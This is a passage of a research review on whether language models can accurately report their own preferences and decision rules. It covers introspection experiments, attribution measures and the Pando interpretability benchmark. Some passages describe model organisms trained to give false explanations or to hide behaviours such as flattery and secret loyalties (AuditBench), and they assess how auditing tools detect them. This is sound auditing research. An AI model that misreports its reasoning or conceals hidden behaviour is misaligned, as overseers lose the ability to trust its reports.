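| Weights in use and reports after extra training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models had learned most of the preferences and could report them moderately well without having seen any of the weights. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, did little or no better than chance, so common sense cannot explain the result. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Some of that may be measurement error, because even perfect reports would not exactly match five weights estimated from only 50 choices.

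For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the random target weights as the correct answers. If they had used the weights the models actually applied when choosing, the models might have improved just by learning how their choices drifted back towards common sense.

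The extra training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers invented another 100 characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and let the models choose as they naturally would. Training on the original characters raised the correlation between reports and choices from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the ability to report generalises beyond trained-in preferences, and note that the highest correlation found in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

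The weights in this last experiment were not random, so common sense could explain some of the reports' accuracy. A model's idea of what Valjean would like could shape both its choices and its reports, and the extra training might only have taught it to express that idea better on a scale from −100 to 100. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses about the same characters would show how much of the accuracy common sense could explain.

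### Stored facts and causal bypassing

A model might report random weights accurately without observing how it makes decisions. While learning to choose for Macbeth, it might also have learned that Macbeth dislikes large condos, and it could recite that fact when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the models introspected.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they argue that it leaves the main question open. On their account, introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. The report must also come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about the model's other states, such as that an answer was a guess. Random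 weights and separate conversations largely satisfy the first requirement, although an outsider could still estimate the weights by sampling many choices, as the researchers did. They do not satisfy the second, because looking up a stored fact about a preference does not involve monitoring a decision.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe a related problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. To show that a model's report is grounded in an internal state, researchers change the state and check whether the report changes with it. But the intervention might change the report by a route that bypasses the state. For example, fine-tuning a model on risky choices might give it a preference for risk and, separately, a stored belief that it is risk-seeking. If the preference disappeared, the model would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

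The distinction matters because models change. Suppose a bank trains a loan model to favour applicants with guarantors, then retrains it on decisions that ignore guarantors. A grounded report would change with the preference, but a stored self-description might stay the same. Morris and Plunkett also expect stored self-knowledge to be less reliable in situations unlike those in training, since training cannot supply a fact for every situation.

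Very small changes to a model can produce accurate self-descriptions. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. An adapter changes a layer's output from *Wx* to

*Wx* + (*α*/*r*) *BAx*,

where *W* is the original matrix of weights, *x* is the layer's input, *A* and *B* are the trained matrices, *α* is a fixed scale and *r* is the rank, which limits how complex the change can be. An adapter of rank 1 in a single layer was enough to make Gemma-2-9B choose risky gambles and describe itself as risk-seeking in every test response. Adding one fixed vector to the original model's activations also produced the self-descriptions every time.

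A vector that pushes activations towards "risk" could make a model pick the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be accurate, but accuracy alone would not show whether the model had based the answer on its preference. Accurate reports of five weights for each of 100 characters are harder to explain with a single vector, though training could still have stored the weights twice, once for choosing and once for reporting.

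Morris and Plunkett thought one existing experiment avoided the problem. In 2025 Jack Lindsey added directions representing particular concepts, such as text in capitals, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, then asked the models whether anything had been injected. A direction for capitals has nothing to do with the idea of injection, so it seemed unlikely to cause a "yes" except through the altered state. (They later added a note that this might not avoid the problem either.)

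Singh and colleagues tested another explanation, that the models were responding to anything unusual. They could not use Lindsey's model, so they repeated the experiment on open models and added a condition where they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. This changes the text without directly editing the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two interventions.

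Better behavioural tests could rule out some of these alternatives, but Singh and colleagues argue that researchers will ultimately need evidence from inside the model. A simple mechanism could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would be caused by the internal state, but the mechanism would not represent that state as its own.

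### Two checkpoints that choose alike and report differently

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence of that kind. They repeated the preference training on open models, whose activations and weights they could examine. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Using a low-rank adapter, they trained each model on the random preferences of 100 characters, but not on reports of those preferences.

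They measured two correlations for each character and averaged them. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights the model uses and the target weights. Faithfulness, in their narrower sense, is the correlation between the weights the model uses and the weights it reports. A high correlation does not guarantee that every part of a report is right. If the model uses the Macbeth weights in the example above but reports −60, 10, 40, 30 and 20, the correlation is 0.89, even though the model wrongly reports that he likes high ceilings and quiet.

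Every model learned to choose well, with a decision performance of about 0.9, but accurate reporting was much rarer. Before the preference training, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both. Training on random preferences removed this match, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative scores, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have only a speculative explanation for this.

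The researchers then tried 15 training configurations for the largest model and kept the best. They compared two checkpoints from that run, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late (3000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early model had already learned most of the preferences but could barely report them. By the late checkpoint, its choices had improved slightly and its reports had improved a lot, although it had still seen no examples of reports. The late model probably scored better than a typical run would, because the researchers chose the configuration partly for its faithfulness.

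The early model's failure also depends on whether it can reason before answering. In these tests the models answered immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same checkpoints write out their reasoning first, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, with no early collapse. The early model could evidently somehow access its preferences when it reasoned first, but not when it had to report the weights immediately.

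### Where in the network the preferences are

To find where the two checkpoints store the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues ablated the adapter one layer at a time, removing what training had added at that layer and leaving the original network in place. One series worked forwards from the first layer, and another worked backwards from the last. After each removal, they measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights.

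In the 64-layer network, the late model responded to these removals five to six layers earlier than the early model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model already has machinery for putting stored information into words, but that it can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough in the network. On this account, the preferences moved to earlier layers during training, where the machinery could use them. The ablations are consistent with this, but two checkpoints from one run can differ in many other ways.

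The researchers therefore controlled which layers could learn the preferences. When they had trained adapters in all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model had learned to choose well but not to report its preferences. They trained it again with adapters in only some layers.

| Layers with adapters | Faithfulness of the reports |
|---|---|
| All 40 | Poor |
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much higher |
| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |
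| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |

With adapters in the first 10 or more layers, the models still reached a decision performance of at least 0.75. The number of trained weights cannot explain the difference, because adapters in the first 20 layers of this network helped and adapters in the last 20 did not. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers chose where to place the adapters and the reports changed as a result.

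Tests on a second model family, Google's Gemma-4, partly supported these findings. In 15 runs on two Gemma-4 models, only runs on the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, reached both decision performance of at least 0.9 and faithfulness of at least 0.8. A faithful Gemma model also held its preferences in early layers. In the Gemma runs, reporting either improved together with choosing or stayed poor, so the delay in reporting seen in Qwen3 may be specific to that model. The link between early storage and accurate reports appears in both families.

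### Comparing the weights behind choices and reports

Early storage could help because the model uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report. Sherburn and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it would be evidence of faithful explanations if the same parts of a model mattered for following a rule and for stating it. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on preferences, using 32 pairs of small adapters.

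Each pair learned the preferences of one new character. One adapter sat on top of the late checkpoint and the other on top of the early one, and both checkpoints stayed fixed. The two adapters had the same training data, settings and starting values. Because the checkpoints already knew how to do the task, the small adapters should have had little to learn beyond the character's preferences. The researchers kept only pairs that met three conditions:

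- Faithfulness was above 0.9 on the late checkpoint and below 0.3 on the early one.
- Both models chose well, with decision performance of at least 0.9.
- Both gave at least 90% of their reports in the correct format.

They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task. They ran the model with the adapter at seven strengths between off and fully on, and used gradients to estimate how much each adapter output moved the predictions towards those of the full adapter. If *δ* is an adapter output and *L* is the distance between the current predictions and the full adapter's, then

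score = average over the seven strengths of *δ* × (∂*L*/∂*δ*), summed over tokens.

This is the version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, which worked better than the plain version in *InterpBench*. *L* covers the prediction of the letter A or B for choices and the predictions of the numbers for reports.

Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between an adapter's scores for choosing and its scores for reporting. Yeo and colleagues used the same measure to compare the activations behind answers and explanations, but they did not know which explanations were true. Here, the truth of a report can be checked against the random weights.

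| | Faithful models | Unfaithful models |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

The difference in average similarity was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, the adapter mattered most at the same layer for both tasks, while in the unfaithful models it mattered most for choices 11 layers later than for reports. Both groups had the same kinds of prompts and answers, so the unfaithful group gives some idea of how much overlap to expect from those alone.

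The result does not depend on the three conditions for choosing pairs. In ten pairs selected at random without them, the difference was 0.21. The result depends more on how many strengths are used to estimate the scores. With one strength instead of seven, the difference was 0.06 and the interval included zero. The difference was 0.10 with three strengths and 0.31 with four, and it stayed between 0.26 and 0.29 with more than four. Coarse estimates would have hidden most of the effect, much as plain attribution patching misjudged important components in other networks.

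A harder problem is that the higher similarity might come from some other effect of longer training, because every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint. Atkinson and colleagues also analyzed the early checkpoint alone, where reports are more accurate for some characters than for others. Across 100 characters, attribution similarity and faithfulness correlated at 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375, so similarity explained about 4% of the variation in faithfulness. The researchers call this a sign of life, not a finding in its own right.

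### Using the parts for one task to perform the other

The attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with real interventions. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, kept the top *k*, set the rest to zero, and tested the model on the other task. For instance, they kept the matrices that mattered most for choosing and checked how much of the adapter's effect on reports remained. They calculated

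fraction recovered = 1 − (distance with *k* matrices) / (distance with none),

where the distance is between the model's predictions and those it makes with the whole adapter. If the distance is 2 with no matrices and 0.5 with the top ten, those ten recover 75% of the adapter's effect.

Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same fraction. In the faithful models, the parts that mattered most for one task therefore contributed heavily to the other. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the faithful adapters, so some of their advantage does not depend on picking the right matrices. Atkinson and colleagues take this result as a sign that the faithful adapters share weights between the tasks more widely.

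Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a separate sign that answers and explanations share a cause in a model trained to predict how its answers would change if part of the input were removed. Patching activations at different places tended to move both together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model whose training did not hold its answers steady.

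### Grounded in the preference or in the decision

These results weaken one form of the stored-fact objection, that the model stored Macbeth's preferences once for choosing and again for reporting. If it had, the two tasks should have relied on largely different adapter weights, as they did in the unfaithful models. In the faithful models the weights overlapped, which makes a completely separate self-description unlikely. But their average similarity was 0.34, far from 1, so the reports could draw partly on the preferences used for choosing and partly on something else.

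A version of the objection still applies, because a model could store Macbeth's preferences once and look them up both to choose and to report. His dislike of large condos would then cause both the choice and the report. The report would be grounded in the preference, but it would not follow that the model had observed itself choosing. This would not meet Singh and colleagues' requirement of a second-order computation, because nothing in this account represents the decision itself.

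Suppose a model that assesses loan applications stores a large weight for income, but a later layer ignores income whenever the applicant has a guarantor. If the model looks up the stored weight to explain why it approved such an applicant, it will report that income mattered a lot. That report would describe the model's general preference correctly but not this decision. The experiments cannot detect this kind of error because they compare each report with the average pattern of many choices.

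Editing a single preference would test grounding more directly. If researchers reversed the stored weight for ceiling height and left the others unchanged, a grounded model should reverse its preference for higher or lower ceilings and report the change, while its reports on the other four attributes stay the same. A scrambled-label control could show how much any edit of that size disturbs the reports. Atkinson and colleagues switched whole layers and matrices on and off, which shows that choices and reports share parts of the network but not that a particular weight in a report comes from the matching preference.

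### Judging a single model

Researchers can calculate attribution similarity without understanding the report, which is an unusual advantage. They need to know which tokens contain the answer, but the answer could be in a code or a language they can't read. This could help with claims about a model's reasoning that nobody can check against its behaviour. But Atkinson and colleagues point out that any such measure must first be shown to work where the truth is known, and they have tested theirs only on five-part preferences and small adapters.

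The measure also separates groups of models better than individual ones. A faithful model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average unfaithful model. A bank whose only loan model scored 0.08 would learn little about whether to believe the model's reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some faithful models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", which report accurately without using the preferences behind their choices. If so, their low scores would be correct, but the experiment can't distinguish this from measurement error.

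Atkinson and colleagues treat a high attribution similarity score as sufficient evidence that a model is faithful. That seems too strong, because a model might use the right preferences and still misreport them, for example by reversing their signs. The score measures which parts of the adapter matter for both tasks, not whether the numbers in the report are correct. The smaller Qwen3 models, whose reports ran opposite to their choices, would be a good test case.

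The hidden preferences are weighted sums, which limits what they can show about explanations of other decisions. In a weighted sum, each attribute counts in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the other attributes are. The sequential loan program checks for a guarantor only if income is low, and no list of weights can express that condition. A model that worked this way could report sensible average weights for income and the guarantor without revealing that it never checked for a guarantor when income was high.

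## Models trained on hidden decision trees and the tools that recover them

A decision tree can express conditional rules, because each answer determines the next question or the final decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow random decision trees. They also controlled whether each model learned to explain its decisions truly, falsely or not at all. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool for examining the model, and predicted 90 more. The results show how much each tool helps when a model's own explanation is true, false or missing.

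### A hidden rule for buying cars

Each model answered one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation involves a violation of an AI system's policy. Every input had ten fields. For cars, they were:

| Field | Possible values | Example car |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Toyota or BMW | BMW |
| Colour | Black or white | Black |
| Drivetrain | Front-wheel or all-wheel | All-wheel |
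| Interior | Leather or cloth | Leather |
| Condition | New or used | New |
| Year | 2000 to 2025 | 2020 |
| Horsepower | 100 to 600 | 300 |
| Miles per gallon (mpg) | 10 to 60 | 30 |
| Seats | 2 to 9 | 5 |
| Price | $5,000 to $100,000 | $50,000 |

For each model, the researchers picked between one and four fields at random and built a tree that tests all of them on every path. The number of fields is the tree's depth. They split numerical fields near the middle and chose the answers so that 40% to 60% of inputs get a "yes". A tree of depth 2, made up here for illustration, might be:

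- If the car gets 35 mpg or less, buy it if the interior is cloth and not if it is leather.
- If the car gets more than 35 mpg, buy it if the interior is leather and not if it is cloth.

The example car gets 30 mpg and has a leather interior, so the answer is "no". Leather counts against this car but would count in favour of a more fuel-efficient one, so a single weight for leather could not describe the rule.

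The training answers for this car would depend on the type of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Training answer |
|---|---|
| None | "no" |
| True | "no, because mpg ≤ 35 and interior = Leather" |
| False | "no, because brand = BMW and price ≤ 52,500" |

To write the false explanations, Zhong and colleagues drew a second tree that used different fields, here brand and price. They listed the conditions that the car met along its path through the second tree, but kept the "no" from the first tree.

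Each model started as Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and learned its rule from 100,000 examples. The training sentences used about 1,000 wordings, and the test used a new one. The researchers kept only models that answered more than 95% of new inputs correctly, and trained 20 for each combination of question, depth and type of explanation. They never put the rule in the prompt, where a tool could have read it.

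"True" here means only that an explanation gives the right conditions for the answer, because Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as trees.

### A limit on what an internal tool can add

If a model will state its rule when asked, a tool that recovers the same rule from the activations has added nothing. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound that makes this exact. Let *D* be the decisions the agent has seen, *V* the model's stated explanations, *W* the output of an internal tool, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Write Acc\* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information. Then

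0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

Here *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the decisions, the explanations and the new input. A tool can improve the best predictions only as far as it adds new information about the answer.

The proof uses the probability of a "yes", which is *p* before the predictor sees the tool's output and *q* afterwards. The best predictor picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½| before and ½ + |*q* − ½| after. The average gain therefore can't exceed the average of |*q* − *p*|. By Pinsker's inequality, that average is at most a multiple of the square root of the information the output gives about the answer.

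Suppose a predictor cannot tell whether the model will buy a car, so *p* is 0.5, and a tool moves the probability to 0.6 or 0.4 equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is about 0.0201 (in natural units), so the bound is √0.01007, or just over 10 percentage points. If the stated explanations had revealed the whole rule, *p* would be 0 or 1, the mutual information would be zero, and no tool could improve the predictions.

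The bound applies to ideal predictors, but real agents don't use all the information they have, so a tool could help a real agent by pointing out a pattern already visible in the ten decisions.

Earlier comparisons often left *D* and *V* uncontrolled. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to admit to these. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With its best tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to complete, it succeeded in 58.0%. Two tools that read activations, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped little. But those two tools used 50 fixed prompts, while the agent could chat freely with the models. The results could therefore reflect how many useful inputs each tool covered as well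 as what it could extract from them. In Pando, every tool works on the same ten inputs.

### The tools

In most of the tests, GPT-5.1 read the ten inputs and decisions, together with one tool's output, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs. In the simplest comparison, GPT-5.1 read only the ten examples. In another, it also read the trained model's stated explanations, which the researchers obtained by starting that model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

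The gradient tool measures how sensitive a decision is to each word of the input. If Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and *e_t* is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, then

importance of a field = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂*e_t*‖, summed over the tokens in that field.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, designed relevance patching as a more accurate form of attribution patching. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output score, dividing each component's share of the score among its inputs so that the total stays roughly the same. Ordinary gradients can distort the total. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, the first input times its gradient is 2 × 3 and the second is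 3 × 2, which add up to 12. Relevance patching changes the gradient calculation so that it halves both products, and they add up to 6. It also treats some quantities as fixed during the backward pass, including how much attention the model pays to each word.

Relevance patching can be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact activation patching for the blocks of neurons in GPT-2 Large, using the task about Mary and John at the shop. The correlation with the exact results was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching, though both took about the same amount of computation. Pando has no second run to patch from, so the researchers used only the modified backward pass and added up the scores of each field's tokens.

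The logit lens treats activations in a language model's middle layers as early guesses at the next token. It converts them into a score for every possible token, just as the model does with the activations in its last layer. *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the method and cautioned that it shows only some of what the activations contain. In one example, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, and the word ranked low among the guesses until the last few layers, though the network must have kept it in some form.

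Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a computation from the input words to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a block of neurons does instead of rebuilding its activations. They replaced the neurons with the transcoders and graphed how internal features influence one another and the output. The graph doesn't show why the model's attention moves information from one word to another, and the substitute network may work differently from the original. Even for short prompts, graphs can have millions of connections. Zhong and colleagues kept only the features related to the ten fields and cut the description to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read it.

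They also used sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma models, along with automatically written descriptions of the autoencoders' features. This table shows what some of the tools produced for a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower. The model's rule was to buy any used car, so only the condition mattered, and the model answered "yes".

| Tool | Output |
|---|---|
| Relevance patching | Condition 7.85, price 6.82, year 4.80, horsepower 3.74, and lower scores for the rest |
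| Stated explanation | Nothing after "yes, because" |
| Logit lens | "Yes" is the leading guess by layer 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder, internal features ranked by gradient | Descriptions in the last layer refer to artistic expressions, legal standards and scientific terms |
| Sparse autoencoder, internal features filtered by keyword | Descriptions refer to an item's condition, but also to the BMW brand, car models and safety |

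### Which tools helped

The table gives the average accuracy on new inputs, half of which had the answer "yes". Each column covers 240 models.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Stated explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
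| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search over trees, without GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any internal tool when the explanations were true, but worse than using the examples alone when they were false. The 90% margins are about two points either way, so it is uncertain whether asking really beat relevance patching and whether false explanations really did harm. Relevance patching more clearly beat the examples alone, by between 3.7 and 6.4 points. Apart from the plain gradient, the other internal tools gave no reliable improvement.

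Accuracy from the examples alone also varies between the columns because they cover different models with different trees. Compared with the examples alone in the same column, asking the models for explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the explanations were true and lowered it by 1.9 points when they were false.

Even perfect explanations of ten decisions would often leave part of the rule unknown. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves. If each is equally likely, ten random inputs reach on average about 16 × [1 − (15/16)¹⁰] ≈ 7.6 of them, so the agent has to guess the decisions at the rest. Ten tokens may also be too few for an explanation with four conditions.

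The false explanations somewhat misled the agent. When its rule included an irrelevant field, that field came from the false explanation more often than expected by chance, with a mention rate of 21.8% against an expected 15.2%. With relevance patching, the rate was 5.7% against an expected 5.1%. But these false explanations were easier to detect than carefully made ones would be. Because the answers came from a different tree, the same stated reason could accompany a "yes" for one car and a "no" for another, which an attentive agent might notice.

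The search over trees had no access to the models' activations or explanations. It generated 200,000 random trees of depths 1 to 4, discarded any that contradicted one of the ten decisions, and had the rest vote on each new input. When the models' explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The search had a major advantage because it started with the information that the rule was a tree over these ten fields, while GPT-5.1 was only asked to find a concise rule. Still, its result shows that GPT-5.1 had not made full use of the examples. Some of relevance patching's benefit might therefore come from directing GPT-5.1 towards rules that the examples already supported. A bank that knew the general form of its loan model's rule might get much of the same benefit from a better search.

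### Deeper trees and fewer examples

Deeper trees were much harder to recover. The next table covers models trained without explanations. Field F1 measures whether the agent's rule named the right fields, but not whether it used them correctly.

| Depth | Accuracy, relevance patching | Accuracy, examples alone | Accuracy, tree search | Field F1, relevance patching | Field F1, examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
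| 1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 83.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 34.0% |

With one relevant field, ten examples are usually enough, so a tool helps little. At depth 4, relevance patching still made the agent much better at naming relevant fields, but this hardly improved its predictions. Copying the decision for the most similar of the ten examples was 59.0% accurate. About 81% of the fields the agent named with relevance patching were relevant, but it named only 46% of the fields in the rule. It also had to work out how the fields combined, and a tree of depth 4 contains 15 tests.

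The tools helped more when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching beat the examples alone by about ten points on models with false explanations or none. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. The ranking was also similar across the three questions, and when the researchers changed the input format or mixed general text into the training data.

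### What the scores respond to

Zhong and colleagues investigated why most internal tools failed. They used each tool to score the importance of every two-valued field for 80 car models trained without explanations. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was scored, such as colour or brand, how much more came from the field's value, and how much more came from whether the field was in the model's rule.

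| Scores from | Which field it is | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive internal features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active internal features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, internal features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

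Relevance patching gave colour an average score of 1.8 in models that did not use it and 10.0 in models that did. For brand, the averages were 3.0 and 10.2. The corresponding logit lens averages were −4.2 and −3.7 for colour and −9.9 and −9.5 for brand, so the logit lens scored colour above brand whether or not either field affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a field's score could distinguish models that used the field from models that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across all ten fields, relevance patching averaged 0.90, the gradient 0.85, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders about 0.5. They conclude that most of these tools reflect how the model represents the task, while gradient-based scores reflect what affects the decision.

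This result is stronger evidence of these tools' weaknesses in practice than of what the activations contain. For sparse autoencoders, the scores counted how often the descriptions of internal features mentioned each field. If a feature responded to a used car only in models that cared about condition, but its description said "affirmative answers", the count would miss it. One of the researchers also explains in *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* that the team did not adapt the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or circuit tracer to the newly trained models. The researcher trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, partly because each field in Pando corresponds to a few words. Gradient scores may be less useful when the reason for a decision is spread across a long document.

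The two successful tools are also the most similar to input tests. They use the network's internals to calculate how the output responds to each field, which a researcher could often measure by changing the field and rerunning the model. Pando's agents could not do this because they had to work with the ten inputs they were given. The researchers themselves established which fields mattered by changing each field's value 10,000 times. Pando therefore doesn't show that internal tools would work better than changing inputs for a bank that can run its loan model as often as it likes.

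### An automated search for better tools

Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the method. Claude Code started with a combination of gradients and stated explanations and tried 78 versions in 25.5 hours, for about $600. It added a list of simple one-field rules that fitted the examples, relevance patching, and instructions to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. It discarded more than 45 other attempts, including ones based on sparse autoencoders, probes and attention weights.

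| Models | Accuracy, relevance patching | Accuracy, final version | Field F1, relevance patching | Field F1, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanations | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Films and policy, no explanations | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| All three questions, false explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

Most of these gains are within the margins of error, and the search found no new source of information about the models. Claude Code developed its versions only on car models, so the small improvements elsewhere at least suggest that it did not just fit the method to one question.

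Random variation makes small gains hard to judge. In a quick test on four models, the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained some of Pando's models and repeated its procedure in *How to train your model organism*. They ran the relevance-patching agent five times on one model with a rule of depth 3, based on mpg, interior and horsepower. GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule each time, none fully correct, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a model whose rule was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, all five runs found the right rule. Averaging over 240 models removes much of this variation, but someone checking a single model with a complicated rule could get a very different answer by running the same tool again.

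An average over examples can also hide errors in the explanation of a single decision. In one of the final version's successes, the model's rule depended only on mpg. Across ten cars, relevance patching gave mpg an average score of 20.7, about twice that of the next field, and GPT-5.1 concluded that the model bought cars with 32 mpg or less. This rule predicted 97% of the other decisions. But for one car with 30 mpg, which the model agreed to buy, three irrelevant fields scored higher than mpg: price scored 6.5, horsepower 6.0 and year 5.5, while mpg scored only 2.5.

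## Whether models with trained-in rules are a fair test

Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to show a chosen behaviour, like Pando's. The name comes from the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals. Results from model organisms apply to an ordinary loan model only if the extra training leaves a model about as easy to explain as it was before. This condition could fail in three ways.

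| What fine-tuning may do | Likely effect on a test of explanations |
|---|---|
| Damage the model's other abilities | Stated explanations look worse than they would in an ordinary model. Internal tools look better by comparison, unless the damage also affects the activations they read. |
| Leave a conspicuous trace in the activations | Internal tools look better than they would on an ordinary model. |
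| Store the rule in an unusual place | Tools that read that place look better, and other tools look worse. |

Models in real use sometimes get similar extra training. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *narrow finetuning is different* that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on a narrow task and deploy them. A bank that fine-tuned a language model on its own past decisions would have something close to a model organism.

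### Damage to other abilities

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) compared three public collections of model organisms with the models they came from. Most kept their general knowledge but followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used its separate reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning and had based its main results on a different set. Another commenter noted that knowledge scores fell mainly in models trained to be poetic, flattering or humorous, which one would not expect to do well on exam questions.

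Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a good model organism:

1. It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and not when the trigger is absent.
2. It keeps the original model's general knowledge and chat quality.
3. Its reasoning text and activations look natural, meaning that they resemble the original model's.

To measure the naturalness of reasoning text, they show another language model some maths solutions written by the original model and some by the trained one, then ask which of the two wrote a new solution. If *d* is the share of correct guesses, then

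naturalness = 2(1 − *d*), up to a maximum of 1.

A judge that can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. A judge that is always right gives a score of 0.

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 Pando car models that had learned to answer without explanations. They then used direct preference optimisation to train new models on the same 80 rules. Pando's original training rewards a model for reproducing the right answer. Direct preference optimisation gives the model a right and a wrong answer and rewards it for making the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. It also discourages large departures from the original model. The new models had to meet the same accuracy standard as Pando's.

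| Score relative to the original Gemma model | Pando's models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Chat quality | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| Naturalness of reasoning text | 46.7% | 88.0% |
| Naturalness of activations | About 99% | About 99% |

A naturalness score of 46.7% means the judge could recognise the Pando model's reasoning about 77% of the time. Deeper trees lowered chat quality more, to 79.6% at depth 4 compared with 89.6% at depth 1.

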